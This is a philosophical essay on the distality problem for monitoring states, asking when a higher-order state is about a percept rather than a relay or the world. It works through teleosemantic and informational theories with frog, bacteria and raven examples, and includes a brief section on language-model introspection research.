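# The Distality Problem for Higher-Order Content: When Is a Monitoring State About the State It Monitors?

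## What a monitoring state could be about

The distality problem is the problem of explaining why an inner state represents one link in the chain of causes that leads to it, and not a nearer or further link. Philosophers have mostly discussed it for perception. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* uses the example of a snake that causes a snake-shaped impression on the retina, which then causes a state in the brain. Most people want to say that the brain state is about the snake, but the impression is the closer cause, so one can ask what makes the state about the snake. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that percepts represent external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images, but this fact is hard to explain.

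Some inner states, which we can call monitoring states, respond to other inner states. A person is plausibly in one when she notices that a wall looks red to her, or feels unsure whether she saw it properly. The distality problem is more awkward for monitoring states because the natural candidate for what they represent, the percept, is in the middle of the causal chain, between the wall and whatever carries the signal onward.

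### Representation, accuracy and order

A representation is a state that is about something, as a belief that spring is coming is about spring. Its content is what it represents as being so, and this settles its accuracy condition, which is what has to be so for the representation to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates error with someone who glimpses a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The target of her state on this occasion is the paper, but its content is *cat*, so the state misrepresents. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong in this way would not be a representation. The cause of a representation on a given occasion can also differ from what the representation is about, since here the state was caused by the paper and not by a cat.

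Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, call a representation first-order when it is about the world or the agent's dealings with it, such as an object, a remembered event, a goal, or a possible action. A higher-order representation is about a first-order one. It might concern how strong the first-order signal is, how noisy it is, or whether it came from the senses or from imagination. They put "about" in quotation marks to stress that what a representation refers to affects how one should study it. They admit that researchers disagree over what a neural representation is, and work with the view that a neural representation requires more than a statistical match between neural activity and something else.

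### The chain and its two wrong answers

Four letters are enough to describe the problem. O is the object or event in the world, say a red wall. F is the first-order state, here a percept of red. R is a relay, a state that carries the signal onward, and M is the monitoring state at the end:

O → F → R → M

"Distal" means further from a given state along the chain of its causes, and "proximal" means nearer. The percept F is distal to M whenever at least one relay lies between them, and the wall is more distal than F. In a brain or computer program there may be many relays, or the "relay" may be a whole stage of processing, but one relay is enough to create the problem.

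Anyone who claims that M represents the percept therefore has to rule out two other candidates, the relay, which is too near, and the wall, which is too far. Taking M to be about the relay is an easy mistake to overlook, because M would still be about something inner. If M were about the wall, it would be one more representation of red, occurring late in the pathway. The frog's prey detector, the textbook case, mostly raises the worry about contents that are too near. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that accounts of content which rely on correlation alone can go wrong in both directions, and they say they know of no earlier argument that such accounts can yield contents that are too distal.

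An account of content can also fail by leaving open which of several candidates is the content, which is different from picking out one definite content at the wrong level. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a companion article also by Artiga and Sebastián, reserves the name "indeterminacy" for the first fault and calls the second the "wrong distality attribution problem". Its example of the second is the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers usually credit with representing faces. Certain neurons in the thalamus, an earlier stage of the visual pathway, are also active whenever a face is in view. An account on which the face area represents those neurons gives a definite answer, but hardly anybody who studies the region would accept it.

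### When the candidates disagree

In ordinary seeing, the wall is red, the percept occurs, the relay is active and M comes on. M is then accurate whichever of the first three it represents, so no number of such cases can show which one it is. What M represents affects whether it is accurate only when a link in the chain is missing. M is active in every row of the table.

| Situation | M means "there is red" | M means "I have a percept of red" | M means "the relay is active" |
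|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination of red: F without O | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Red is present, but M comes on by another route: O without F | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| The relay fires by itself: neither O nor F | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |

The middle row assumes that the other route bypasses the relay as well as the percept. Sebastián and Artiga describe such a route, which they call a deviant path. Suppose that another stimulus, which usually occurs with red things, can trigger M directly. When the visual system misses a red thing and no percept forms, this stimulus still triggers M.

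Hallucinations and deviant paths distinguish the wall from the two inner candidates, but not the percept from the relay, because those two columns agree in the first two rows. Distinguishing the percept from the relay requires a case in which one is active without the other. So an experimenter who produces a false percept and finds that M responds has not yet shown that M is about the percept.

A researcher can use the table to tell whether M is accurate only if she already knows what M means. Otherwise, she can observe that M is active during a hallucination, but not that M is *mistaken*. To count the activation as an error, she needs an independent reason, such as how other parts of the system use M or what evolution or training shaped it to do. Theories of content are largely rival proposals about what that reason should be.

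### Causing, correlating and representing

Three claims about M and F sound alike:

- F causes M.
- M correlates with F.
- M represents F.

F causes M if a change in F would, other things equal, have changed M. Causing M cannot be sufficient for being what M represents, because the wall and the relay cause M too. It is also not necessary on each occasion. The crumpled paper produced a representation of a cat when there was no cat in the street, and a monitoring state might likewise represent a percept that has not occurred.

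Two things correlate when they tend to occur together, which does not require a causal link between them. A loud bang can produce both an experience of sound and, by a separate pathway, a startle reflex. The experience and the reflex correlate well, although neither causes the other. If red objects caused F and M by separate pathways, M would likewise correlate with F even though F had no effect on M. Correlation is also widespread. As Artiga and Sebastián point out, any state that enters into causal relations carries information about its possible causes and effects, and we do not want to say that every such state is a representation.

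The thing a state correlates with best may not be what the state is about. Artiga and Sebastián use the example of the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that only bees and drone flies set off a certain state in a predator, that each insect is equally likely to do so, and that 60% of these insects are drone flies. Drone flies then cause 60% of the state's activations. Yet the predator leaves the insect alone, which makes sense if the state means *bee* but not if it means *drone fly*, since drone flies are safe to eat. One could reply that the state means only *bee-looking thing*. Artiga and Sebastián concede that this has some plausibility for simple animals, though not for human beings, who can surely think about bees. I doubt that the example settles much about simple animals, because the reply chooses a more proximal content, and the distality problem is whether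 to make that choice. The example does show that counting what activates a state isn't enough to determine what the state means.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, borrow the philosopher William Ramsey's test that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the temperature changes. They argue that describing the strip as representing temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. By the same standard, a state that reliably follows a percept might be just a relay.

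### Representing a percept as a percept

Higher-order content, or metarepresentation, is content about another representation. Some authors also require that M represent F *as a representation*; it is not enough that F is one. For example, a postal scale responds to a letter only as an object with a weight, while a reader takes it as a message that might be false.

A monitoring state could resemble either. "That activity is strong" is about F in the way the scale's reading is about the letter. "I have a percept of red" treats F as having a content of its own, and "my percept is probably wrong" treats F as something that can be accurate or inaccurate. The table does not separate these two kinds of content, because a state that meant only "activity of that type is occurring" would be right and wrong in the same rows as one that meant "I have a percept of red", provided that activity of that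 type is always a percept of red.

The stricter requirement also calls for an account of what it takes to represent something as a representation. Sebastián and Artiga note that this requires first saying what distinguishes representations from other states, which correlation-based theories are not meant to do. It seems best to separate the two questions and ask first whether M is about F at all, because if it is not, there is no need to ask the stricter one.

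### Why the answer matters

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when its subject is in some suitable way aware of being in it. This awareness must be about the state itself, not only about what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains the difference for the version that posits an "inner sense". People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, can guess accurately about things they report not seeing. On the inner-sense view, their percepts may have the content *red* and still be unconscious. A percept of red is conscious when a further state targets it, with the content *experience of red* or *seems red*. If the further state's content were only *red*, it would be a second percept of red, and the theory would not explain how conscious percepts differ from unconscious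 ones. The right content may still not be enough, since, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* notes, a person can unconsciously monitor cognitive states of which she is wholly unaware.

What a monitoring state is about also matters for more practical reasons in research on metacognition, the capacity to monitor and assess one's own cognition. Peters and Azimi Asrari review evidence that people whose confidence better matches their accuracy tend to learn about their surroundings faster. They also describe a theory in which a monitoring mechanism classifies a percept as coming from the world or from the brain's own activity, and a misclassification produces a hallucination. A signal that means "there is red" cannot make this distinction, because it does not represent where the percept came from.

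Sebastián and Artiga think this makes the problem worse than it is for the frog. A theorist can accept that the frog's state represents a pattern of light and still explain why the frog snaps at flies. With monitoring states, they argue, the two attributions predict quite different behaviour. For example, an animal with an additional signal that there is red has more reason to reach for the fruit, while an animal whose signal means that its percept of red is unreliable has reason to look again. That seems right in principle, but a faint stimulus usually produces a faint percept, so the predictions can be hard to distinguish in practice.

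The question takes a new form with language models, because they produce fluent sentences about their own processing whether or not anything inside them monitors it. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a definition of introspection by Comsa and Shanahan that requires a causal connection between the state and the report. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites Morris and Plunkett for the worry that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

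Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, and that this dependence not run through text the model has already produced. Lindsey also requires that the report derive from an internal representation *of* the state, but says the experiments do not demonstrate this directly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for it is still insufficient. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria but interprets its results more favourably, as support for a functional kind of metacognition.

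The disagreement affects how far anyone can rely on such reports. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a model's internal state, roughly the overall size of the numbers in it, passes a threshold. If alterations usually raise the norm, the sentence will usually be true. It will be false when the norm is high for another reason, and an alteration that leaves the norm low will go unreported.

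## The frog's prey detector: how a signal can be about a distant cause

When a small, dark thing moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal that triggers a tongue strike at it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published the classic study of these signals, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in 1959, and philosophers have used the case to test theories of content ever since.

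The frog's signal is a first-order state, so it raises a simpler version of the distality problem than a monitoring state does. The signal correlates with two causes closer than the passing object, the light that the object reflects and the pattern this light makes on the retina.

The signal also correlates with several properties of the object. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, treats this as a separate problem. Theorists have proposed that the signal means *fly*, *something small, dark and moving*, or *food*. A single insect has all three properties at once, so these candidates are at the same point on the causal chain. The table shows how they differ when the frog strikes.

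| What sets off the signal | "A certain pattern is on the retina" | "Something small, dark and moving is there" | "A fly is there" | "Food is there" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A small edible beetle | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| A pellet that someone flicks past | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| A lamp that throws the same pattern onto the retina | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

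The beetle and pellet cases bear on which property of the object the signal represents. Only the lamp case separates the retinal pattern from every candidate outside the frog for what the signal represents. Much of the literature on frogs concerns beetles and pellets, and a theory can handle those cases without explaining the lamp case.

Monitoring states raise both questions too. The question of distance is whether M is about the relay, the percept or the wall. If M is about the percept, the second question is whether M represents the percept's strength, reliability or content.

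### Many routes to one cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several revisions of Fred Dretske's theory, which starts from a relation he calls indication. One state indicates another if, given certain background conditions, it never occurs without the other. Indication leaves no room for error, because a state that occurs without the other doesn't indicate it. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error because something can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart may fail to pump.

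He then found a difficulty, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets whose attraction to magnetic north steers the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is if their function is to indicate it, but they have misrepresented nothing if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection could hardly have favoured indicating the sediment without also favouring indicating the field, because the magnets indicate the sediment only by indicating the field.

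Suppose the bacteria also had a light sensor, so that two channels led to the same state. Dretske saw that the state would not be about the sediment just because both channels have the sediment in common. One can still describe the state as indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and a disjunction of proximal causes like this will generally correlate with the state at least as well as the distal cause does. In 1986 he therefore added the requirement that the creature be able to learn any number of new routes to the same distal feature. No closed list of proximal conditions would then capture what the state has the function of indicating.

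A frog with one fixed visual route to its prey does not meet this requirement, so on Dretske's 1986 view its signal has no determinate distal content. Some people will accept that result for frogs, but the requirement seems to have the same result for innate perceptual systems in general, which is harder to accept. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition. Philosophers also disagree about whether it works for creatures that do learn. At any given moment such a creature has learned only finitely many routes, so a critic can say that its signal is about a disjunction of the proximal stimuli on those routes rather than the distal cause.

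To meet the requirement, a monitoring state M would have to respond to the same percept through several relays and be able to recruit more. With only one relay, M is in the same position as the bacteria. Several relays are still not enough, for a reason absent from the frog example. A percept of the wall is itself only one route to the wall. Suppose M also comes on when someone tells the person that the wall is red, or when she remembers painting it. All these occasions involve the wall, so by Dretske's reasoning M is about the wall. To be about the percept, M would have to respond to the percept through varied relays and stay off when information about the wall arrives by another route.

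Chris Eliasmith, who ties content to statistical dependence, suggests that a representation cannot be about anything that an internal computation links to it. This would stop the frog's signal from being about activity in its own retina, but by definition it would also stop M from being about F. Artiga and Sebastián object partly on this ground, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. They add that the proposal doesn't exclude proximal causes outside the head, such as photons. They think a notion of function might do better, but they point out that if function determines the right distance, correlation may do little to determine content.

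### What has to be so for the tongue to succeed

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both derive a signal's content from how a system uses it. Millikan calls whatever uses the signal its consumer, which in the frog is the mechanism that produces the strike. On her view, the signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job the way its ancestors did when they helped frogs survive. Ancestral strikes helped when there was food at the place and time of the signal, so the signal means that frog food is there. This rules out proximal causes as the content, because neither light nor a retinal image feeds a frog.

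Ancestral frogs also needed oxygen and normal gravity, and nobody wants the signal to be about those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several interpreters of Millikan count only conditions that are specific to the signal and do not normally hold when it is absent. Other conditions are harder to exclude, such as the fly being free of infection or no crow being nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive nothing that carries information about such things, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing signals that correspond to them. This seems reasonable, although it makes content depend partly on the mechanism's input, and many readers took the theory to be about use alone.

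Papineau (2016) states the general rule in *Teleosemantics*. If a signal prompts some behaviour in a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end, the signal represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour achieves that end. Papineau's example is the eagle call of vervet monkeys, which makes other monkeys look up. Even if clouds and aeroplanes prompted most of the calls, the call would mean *eagle*, because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

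It is less clear which success should count. A frog gains nothing from catching an insect unless it swallows the insect, and nothing from swallowing it unless it absorbs the nutrients. So one could also read the signal as *stomach filler*, *nutrient source* or *reproduction enhancer*. Papineau answers that each component has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's function is to pump blood. If the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault while the heart is working perfectly. A frog's prey-catching system has likewise done its part once it has caught the insect, whatever the stomach does next, so Papineau concludes that the signal means *flying insect*. He and Millikan agree about how distant the signal's content is but disagree about which property it represents.

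Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a well-known objection to both. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them out of the valley, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On a consumer-based theory, the state means something like *no snorf here*. Pietroski finds this implausible because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

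Papineau replies that the intuition depends on picturing a general-purpose visual system. If the state guided many kinds of behaviour with different ends, redness might well be the condition that ensured they all succeeded, but if it only ever triggers the climb, *snorf-free* is a natural reading. The reply is fair, but it raises a problem for simple monitoring states. Suppose weak percepts trigger M, M makes an animal keep still, and keeping still helps only because percepts tend to be weak at dusk, when predators are about. By the consumer rule, M means something like *dangerous hour*. M would be about the percept if the behaviour it prompted succeeded *because* the percept was weak, as when the animal looks again and gets a better view.

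The consumer of a monitoring state does not have to control behaviour directly. Papineau allows consumers whose purpose is to build further representations, and describes an edge detector whose output another mechanism uses to represent whole objects. The output is an inner state that is produced by perceptual processing and contributes to further inner states, but it still represents edges in the world, because the second mechanism treats it in ways appropriate to edges. So the fact that M takes F as input and passes something on to other inner states does not show that M is about F.

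Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also ties content to success, but doesn't require a system to divide neatly into producers and consumers. On his account, the system must achieve some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised this outcome. The system must also achieve it through inner components that stand in relations it can exploit, such as correlations with features of the environment. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the robustness condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

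On this approach, a correlation matters for content when it helps to explain the system's success at its task. The frog's task is to catch insects, and the signal's correlation with an insect at a certain place explains why the strike lands there, which favours an external content. However, the signal's correlation with the retinal pattern also helps to explain how the frog catches insects, so one might wonder why the first correlation should count as *the* explanatory one. Frances Egan raises a related objection, that Shea's account contains a pragmatic element he does not recognise. She also argues that on his account contents explain nothing. Shea disputes both objections.

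Applying the account to M requires counting the rest of the system as part of M's environment, which seems harmless. M would then represent the percept if M's correlation with the percept explained some stabilised success better than its correlation with the wall did. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because percepts are useful mostly as sources of information about walls.

### What selection favoured a response to

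Karen Neander thought that consumer-based theories assign the wrong contents for the purposes of vision science. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features first, and only later any deeper property that matters for survival, such as being edible. If the signal meant *food*, the frog's visual system would represent the deeper property without representing the surface features.

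Her own theory starts from what perceptual systems respond to. Red things cause a visual system to go into a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly for this disposition, the system has the function of responding to red in this way, and the state represents red. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. The frog's signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there.

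Although this content is modest, Neander's theory still allows a frog to get it wrong, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch all sorts of things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs. But on her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a flying speck of mud has made no mistake, and Papineau thinks it has. He traces the disagreement to her assumption that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful.

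So far the theory leaves open whether the frog's state represents the object or the light it reflects, since selection favoured responding to both. Neander argues that frogs' ancestors did better by responding to patterns of light because this was a means of responding to objects, and not the reverse. She adds a clause to the theory saying that when two causes are related in this way, the state represents the more distal one.

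This clause excludes the relay as what a monitoring state is about, because responding to the relay is a means of responding to the percept. But responding to the percept may itself have been a means of responding to the wall, and then the clause excludes the percept too. M is about the percept only if selection favoured sensitivity to percepts for some reason besides the information they carry about walls. The frog example doesn't help here, since nobody supposes that frogs respond to flies as a means of responding to some more distant cause.

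Some critics doubt that the clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. Schulte defends its consistency but argues that her theory gives the wrong contents in certain hypothetical cases, and arguably in real ones such as smell. He keeps her general approach but adds an appeal to perceptual constancy. A constancy mechanism keeps the response to an object's property steady while the stimulation varies. For example, a friend who walks away does not seem to shrink, although her image on the retina does. On Schulte's account, as *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* summarises it, a perceptual state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it and two other conditions hold.

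This makes the frog's case an empirical question. Its signal is a candidate for distal content if it tracks the size of objects over a range of distances, but not if it depends only on the size of the retinal image. Justin Garson objects that the central component of this solution is just a restrictive version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. The two solutions are similar, since constancy also involves many proximal routes to one distal cause. But Schulte's narrower requirement has the advantage of applying to innate systems that cannot learn new routes.

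Constancy also suggests a way to test what a monitoring state M represents. An experimenter could alter the relay's activity, perhaps by amplifying it, while the percept stayed the same. If M stayed the same too, it would be compensating for the relay, much as vision compensates for distance. The experimenter could then dim the lights, so that the percept of the wall changed while the wall did not. If M represents the percept, it should change as well. If M instead compensated for the change, it would be behaving like an ordinary colour-constancy mechanism and would be a better candidate for representing the wall.

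### Recovering from a mistake

Dretske, Millikan and Neander look for the source of content in a creature's past, while Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, looks at where its learning is heading. His theory covers systems that predict their sensory input, compare the prediction with what arrives, and revise their representations when the two differ. On his account, a representation's content in a given environment is whatever property the representation would tend to indicate better if this process revised it.

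A child who calls the first tiger she sees a big kitty shows why one might want such a theory. She has never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past discriminations don't single out cats. But she will very likely learn the difference, and Buckner thinks we should say that her representation means *cat* even when she misapplies it to the tiger.

The account may look circular, since it defines content by the correction of errors, and an error seems to be a failure to match the content. Buckner replies that the system does not need to know the content to detect an error. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, the mismatch is enough to prompt a revision, and only revisions that reduce later mismatches tend to last.

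Frogs do badly by this standard. Jerry Fodor remarked that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever, whereas a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can discover the mistake and correct it. If frogs are this inflexible, the signal has no forward-looking content. Buckner allows that it may have a more basic kind of content, which comes from natural selection. This is reasonable, but we still need one of the other theories to solve the frog's distality problem.

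His positive case comes from ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when a rival is watching. Researchers had long disagreed about whether such animals represent *seeing* or only *line of gaze*, the visible direction of another animal's head or eyes. In a 2016 experiment by Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, ravens first learned to spy through a peephole on food that an experimenter was hiding. Later each raven hid its own food beside an open peephole, with no rival in view, while a loudspeaker played recorded sounds of another raven. The birds behaved as they did when a rival could see them through an open window, and differently from when the window was closed and they could only hear a rival.

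No gaze was visible, so line of gaze cannot explain the result. A sceptic could add "open peephole" to the list of cues, as in the disjunction objection to Dretske, but we could have predicted that ravens would respond to this new cue from the claim that they represent seeing. The example is also closer to monitoring states than the frog is, because seeing is an inner state, although here it is another bird's.

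By analogy, M would be about a percept if the system revised M whenever M misrepresented the percept, and recruited new relays when they improved the match. The system would need some evidence about the percept that did not come from M. If its only evidence were later evidence about the wall, correction would make M a better detector of red walls. It is also unclear whether the analogy holds for components of a system, because Buckner assigns forward-looking contents to whole animals. Buckner contrasts this with Shea's claim that one component, the reward signal in certain learning models, is metarepresentational.

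Hundertmark (2023) raises a further worry in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, although the paper targets two other theories. One of them, Timothy Schroeder's, requires that whatever produces a representation be disposed to change it when it fails to match the world. In darkness or behind a blindfold, nothing would change it, so a perceptual state would lose its content. One can reply that only the disposition under *standard* conditions matters. Hundertmark argues that what makes conditions standard is most plausibly the system's history of selection or design, so the theory would depend on history after all. Buckner's definition may face a version of this dilemma, because it refers to learning that is functioning properly and so needs an account of proper functioning.

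### Whether the signal has a single content

These disagreements might suggest that the frog's signal has no single content. Fodor argued for something like this by imagining that flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the detector's function either way. A content that depends on which description we choose is not a natural fact about the frog.

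The coincidence is unrealistic, but the problem does not depend on it. Selection favoured the detector because responding to small, dark, moving things helped frogs catch them, and eating them provided nutrients. That explanation includes both the look of the prey and its food value.

Neander and Millikan can each reply that their theory picks out one content, but this is not very reassuring when different theories pick out different contents. Neander's gives *small, dark, moving thing* and Millikan's gives *frog food*. Nicholas Agar proposes *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez argues for the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which is roughly *fly*.

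Others accept the indeterminacy, including Daniel Dennett, who considers it unproblematic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman defended the same conclusion in 2021, comparing the indeterminacy to vagueness and giving reasons to think that it does not spread to human beliefs. Such indeterminacy would explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about frogs. Papineau used to think the frog's signal was indeterminate because it could equally belong to a prey-catching, prey-swallowing or prey-digesting system, but he changed his mind when he came to appreciate Neander's notion of specific functions.

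Hutto and Myin conclude, more radically, that theories based on function explain only a relation between inner states and the world that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, defend such theories against Hutto and Myin. Piccinini takes a middle position and requires only that content be determinate enough for the system's purposes.

That standard seems about right for the frog, but it does not allow every question about content to stay open. In a passage that Buckner quotes, Dretske warns that without a determinate function, one can always excuse a system's errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate. The candidates that divide Neander from Millikan are all properties of the same insect, so their dispute leaves the distance of the content settled. It might be similarly tolerable to leave open whether M is about a percept's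 strength or its reliability. But if it were unsettled whether M is about the percept or the wall, there would be no fact about whether M is accurate during a hallucination.

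## A detector of red and the state that monitors it: what correlation can settle

Philosophers who write about the frog usually appeal to something besides correlation, such as a history of selection or learning. Correlation alone would be simpler, and neuroscientists often treat it as enough. Since Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the cat's visual cortex in the 1950s, many researchers have decided what a neuron represents by finding the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly. Informational theories of content turn this method into an account of what representation is.

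Sebastián and Artiga argue that these theories cannot distinguish a state that represents a percept from one that represents the world and is merely caused in part by a percept. Their conclusion seems right, but some of the steps in the argument fail as stated. Repairing them shows how much depends on which candidate contents a theory allows.

### Usher's two conditions

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. If dogs are more likely than foxes to trigger a certain state, the state represents dogs even when a fox triggers it. The theory is meant to leave room for error, which Dretske's notion of indication did not.

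Sebastián and Artiga state the theory as a pair of conditions. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. A state M represents S if and only if:

1. P(M | S) is higher than P(M | X) for every other candidate X.
2. P(S | M) is higher than P(S | N) for every other representation N that the organism has.

We can call (1) the forward condition, because it goes from the thing to the state, and (2) the backward condition. Artiga and Sebastián explain why the backward condition is needed with the example of a group of neurons that responds to mammals in general. Dogs might be more likely to activate this group than any other animal. The group still would not represent dogs if the brain had another group that responded to dogs in particular, because activity in that second group makes the presence of a dog more probable than activity in the mammal group does.

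Usher himself presented the conditions as two separate schemes, each determining its own kind of content. Rosa Cao raises this objection in a commentary on an earlier version of the argument, which Sebastián and Artiga presented in *Information and Metacognition*. They reply that the objection makes little difference, because a case that meets both conditions also meets each one separately.

### The percept and the states that feed it

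Suppose someone sees a red ball roll past, and let F be their percept of a moving red thing. The visual system processes colour and motion in different pathways and then combines the results, so F normally occurs only after a colour state and a motion state. The ball produces F by producing these two states. Sebastián and Artiga infer that F is at least as probable given both states as given the ball, in which case the forward condition does not favour the ball over the two states.

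The backward condition might still let F represent the ball rather than the two earlier states, because F can represent those states only if it is their best indicator. But sometimes it will be, as in a simple organism that has no other representations, or in an environment where most moving things are red and most red things move. F would then be about activity in the perceiver's own visual system, and an ordinary percept would count as a metarepresentation.

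The earlier version of this argument used only the motion state. Dan Ryder, the other commentator, pointed out that this fails if many moving things are green or blue, because the motion state then often occurs without leading to F. He suggested using the colour and motion states together, and Sebastián and Artiga adopted the change. A defender of the theory could object that a combination of two brain states is an artificial thing for a percept to represent. Sebastián and Artiga answer that *moving red object* is also a combination.

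They also think a single chain would be enough, in which a red object causes a state that represents redness, which causes a percept of a red object. Ryder doubts that such chains exist, because the brain would need a further state to keep track of the object. They reply that part of what a state represents need not be represented by any earlier state. The fusiform face area, for example, plausibly represents faces, but researchers do not usually assume that an earlier stage does too.

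Cao objects that perceptual constancy reverses the comparison, since many different early states can lead to the same percept of red. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the percept still correlates at least as well with the whole list of those early states, joined by "or". They could have answered more simply that the forward condition compares how likely the percept is *given* each early state, and the percept may be very likely given any one of them, however many others there are.

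### What the data processing inequality guarantees

Sebastián and Artiga support the forward comparison with a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, which is how much learning about one thing tells you, on average, about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit. If X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z share no more information than X and Y do, and no more than Y and Z do. Each further step can lose information about X but cannot add any. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) describes the theorem as the method of choice for proving impossibility results in the field, and surveys stronger versions that depend on the particular links in the chain.

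Suppose the wall is red half the time, and each later state in the chain from the wall to the monitoring state copies the one before it, with occasional mistakes in both directions. F fails to match O 10% of the time, R fails to match F 5% of the time, and M fails to match R 5% of the time.

| Candidate for what M represents | How often M fails to match it | Information M shares with it | Probability of M given it |
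|---|---|---|---|
| The relay R | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.95 |
| The percept F | 9.5% | 0.55 bits | 0.905 |
| The red wall O | 17.6% | 0.33 bits | 0.824 |

(The mismatches do not simply add up, because two mistakes can cancel.)

M correlates better with the percept than with the wall, as Sebastián and Artiga expect, but it correlates better still with the relay. They describe monitoring states as if the percept caused them directly, and they accept that M will ordinarily meet the forward condition with respect to F. M fails that condition if there is even one relay in between. If the relay counts as a representation, M fails the backward condition too, because the relay is the better indicator of the percept, matching it on 95% of occasions while M matches it on only 90.5%. So an informational theory has trouble with M even in the circumstances that Sebastián and Artiga consider favourable to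 the theory.

They make a small slip in applying the theorem. They use it to compare amounts of information about the *object*, but the forward condition concerns information about the state whose content is in question. The slip is harmless because the theorem covers both.

A larger gap arises because mutual information is an average over every combination of presence and absence, including occasions when the wall is not red and M is inactive. The forward condition covers only occasions when the candidate is present. A candidate could therefore share more information with M and still do worse in the forward comparison.

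Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that the step is safe under a certain condition. They study chains of evidence, such as a report that someone reported a miracle, and relate their result to the data processing inequality. The condition is that the middle link "screens off" one end of the chain from the other. In our case, learning whether the wall is red must not change the probability of M once we know that F is present, or once we know that it is absent.

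It works because, under screening off, P(M | O) is an average of P(M | F) and P(M | not F), weighted by the proportions of red-wall occasions with and without F. If F makes M more likely, this average cannot be higher than P(M | F), and it equals P(M | F) only if a red wall guarantees the percept. F does make M more likely in the table's chain, so the probabilities in the last column fall in the same order as the bits.

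Sebastián and Artiga also give an informal reason for the forward comparison, but it holds only if the ball and the pair of colour and motion states are equally common. They claim that the forward comparison favours the ball if and only if F occurs with the ball but without the two states more often than it occurs with both states but without the ball. This difference shows only whether F accompanies the ball more often than it accompanies the two states. P(F | ball) also depends on how often the ball passes without producing F.

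### The monitor and the wall

The argument in the other direction starts with a genuine monitoring state M, whose content is supposed to be that a percept of red is occurring. Sebastián and Artiga try to show that Usher's conditions can make M about red things instead. They concede this will not usually happen, but describe two arrangements in which it could.

In one of them, M has a stricter threshold than F. They borrow the idea from a model of metacognition as a filter, in which M becomes active only when the percept is strong enough. In their example, red objects trigger F 60% of the time and pink objects 15% of the time. They suppose that red objects produce the level of F that M requires with a probability of 0.8. Since 0.8 is more than 0.6, they conclude that a red object is more probable given M than given F, so M is the best indicator of red.

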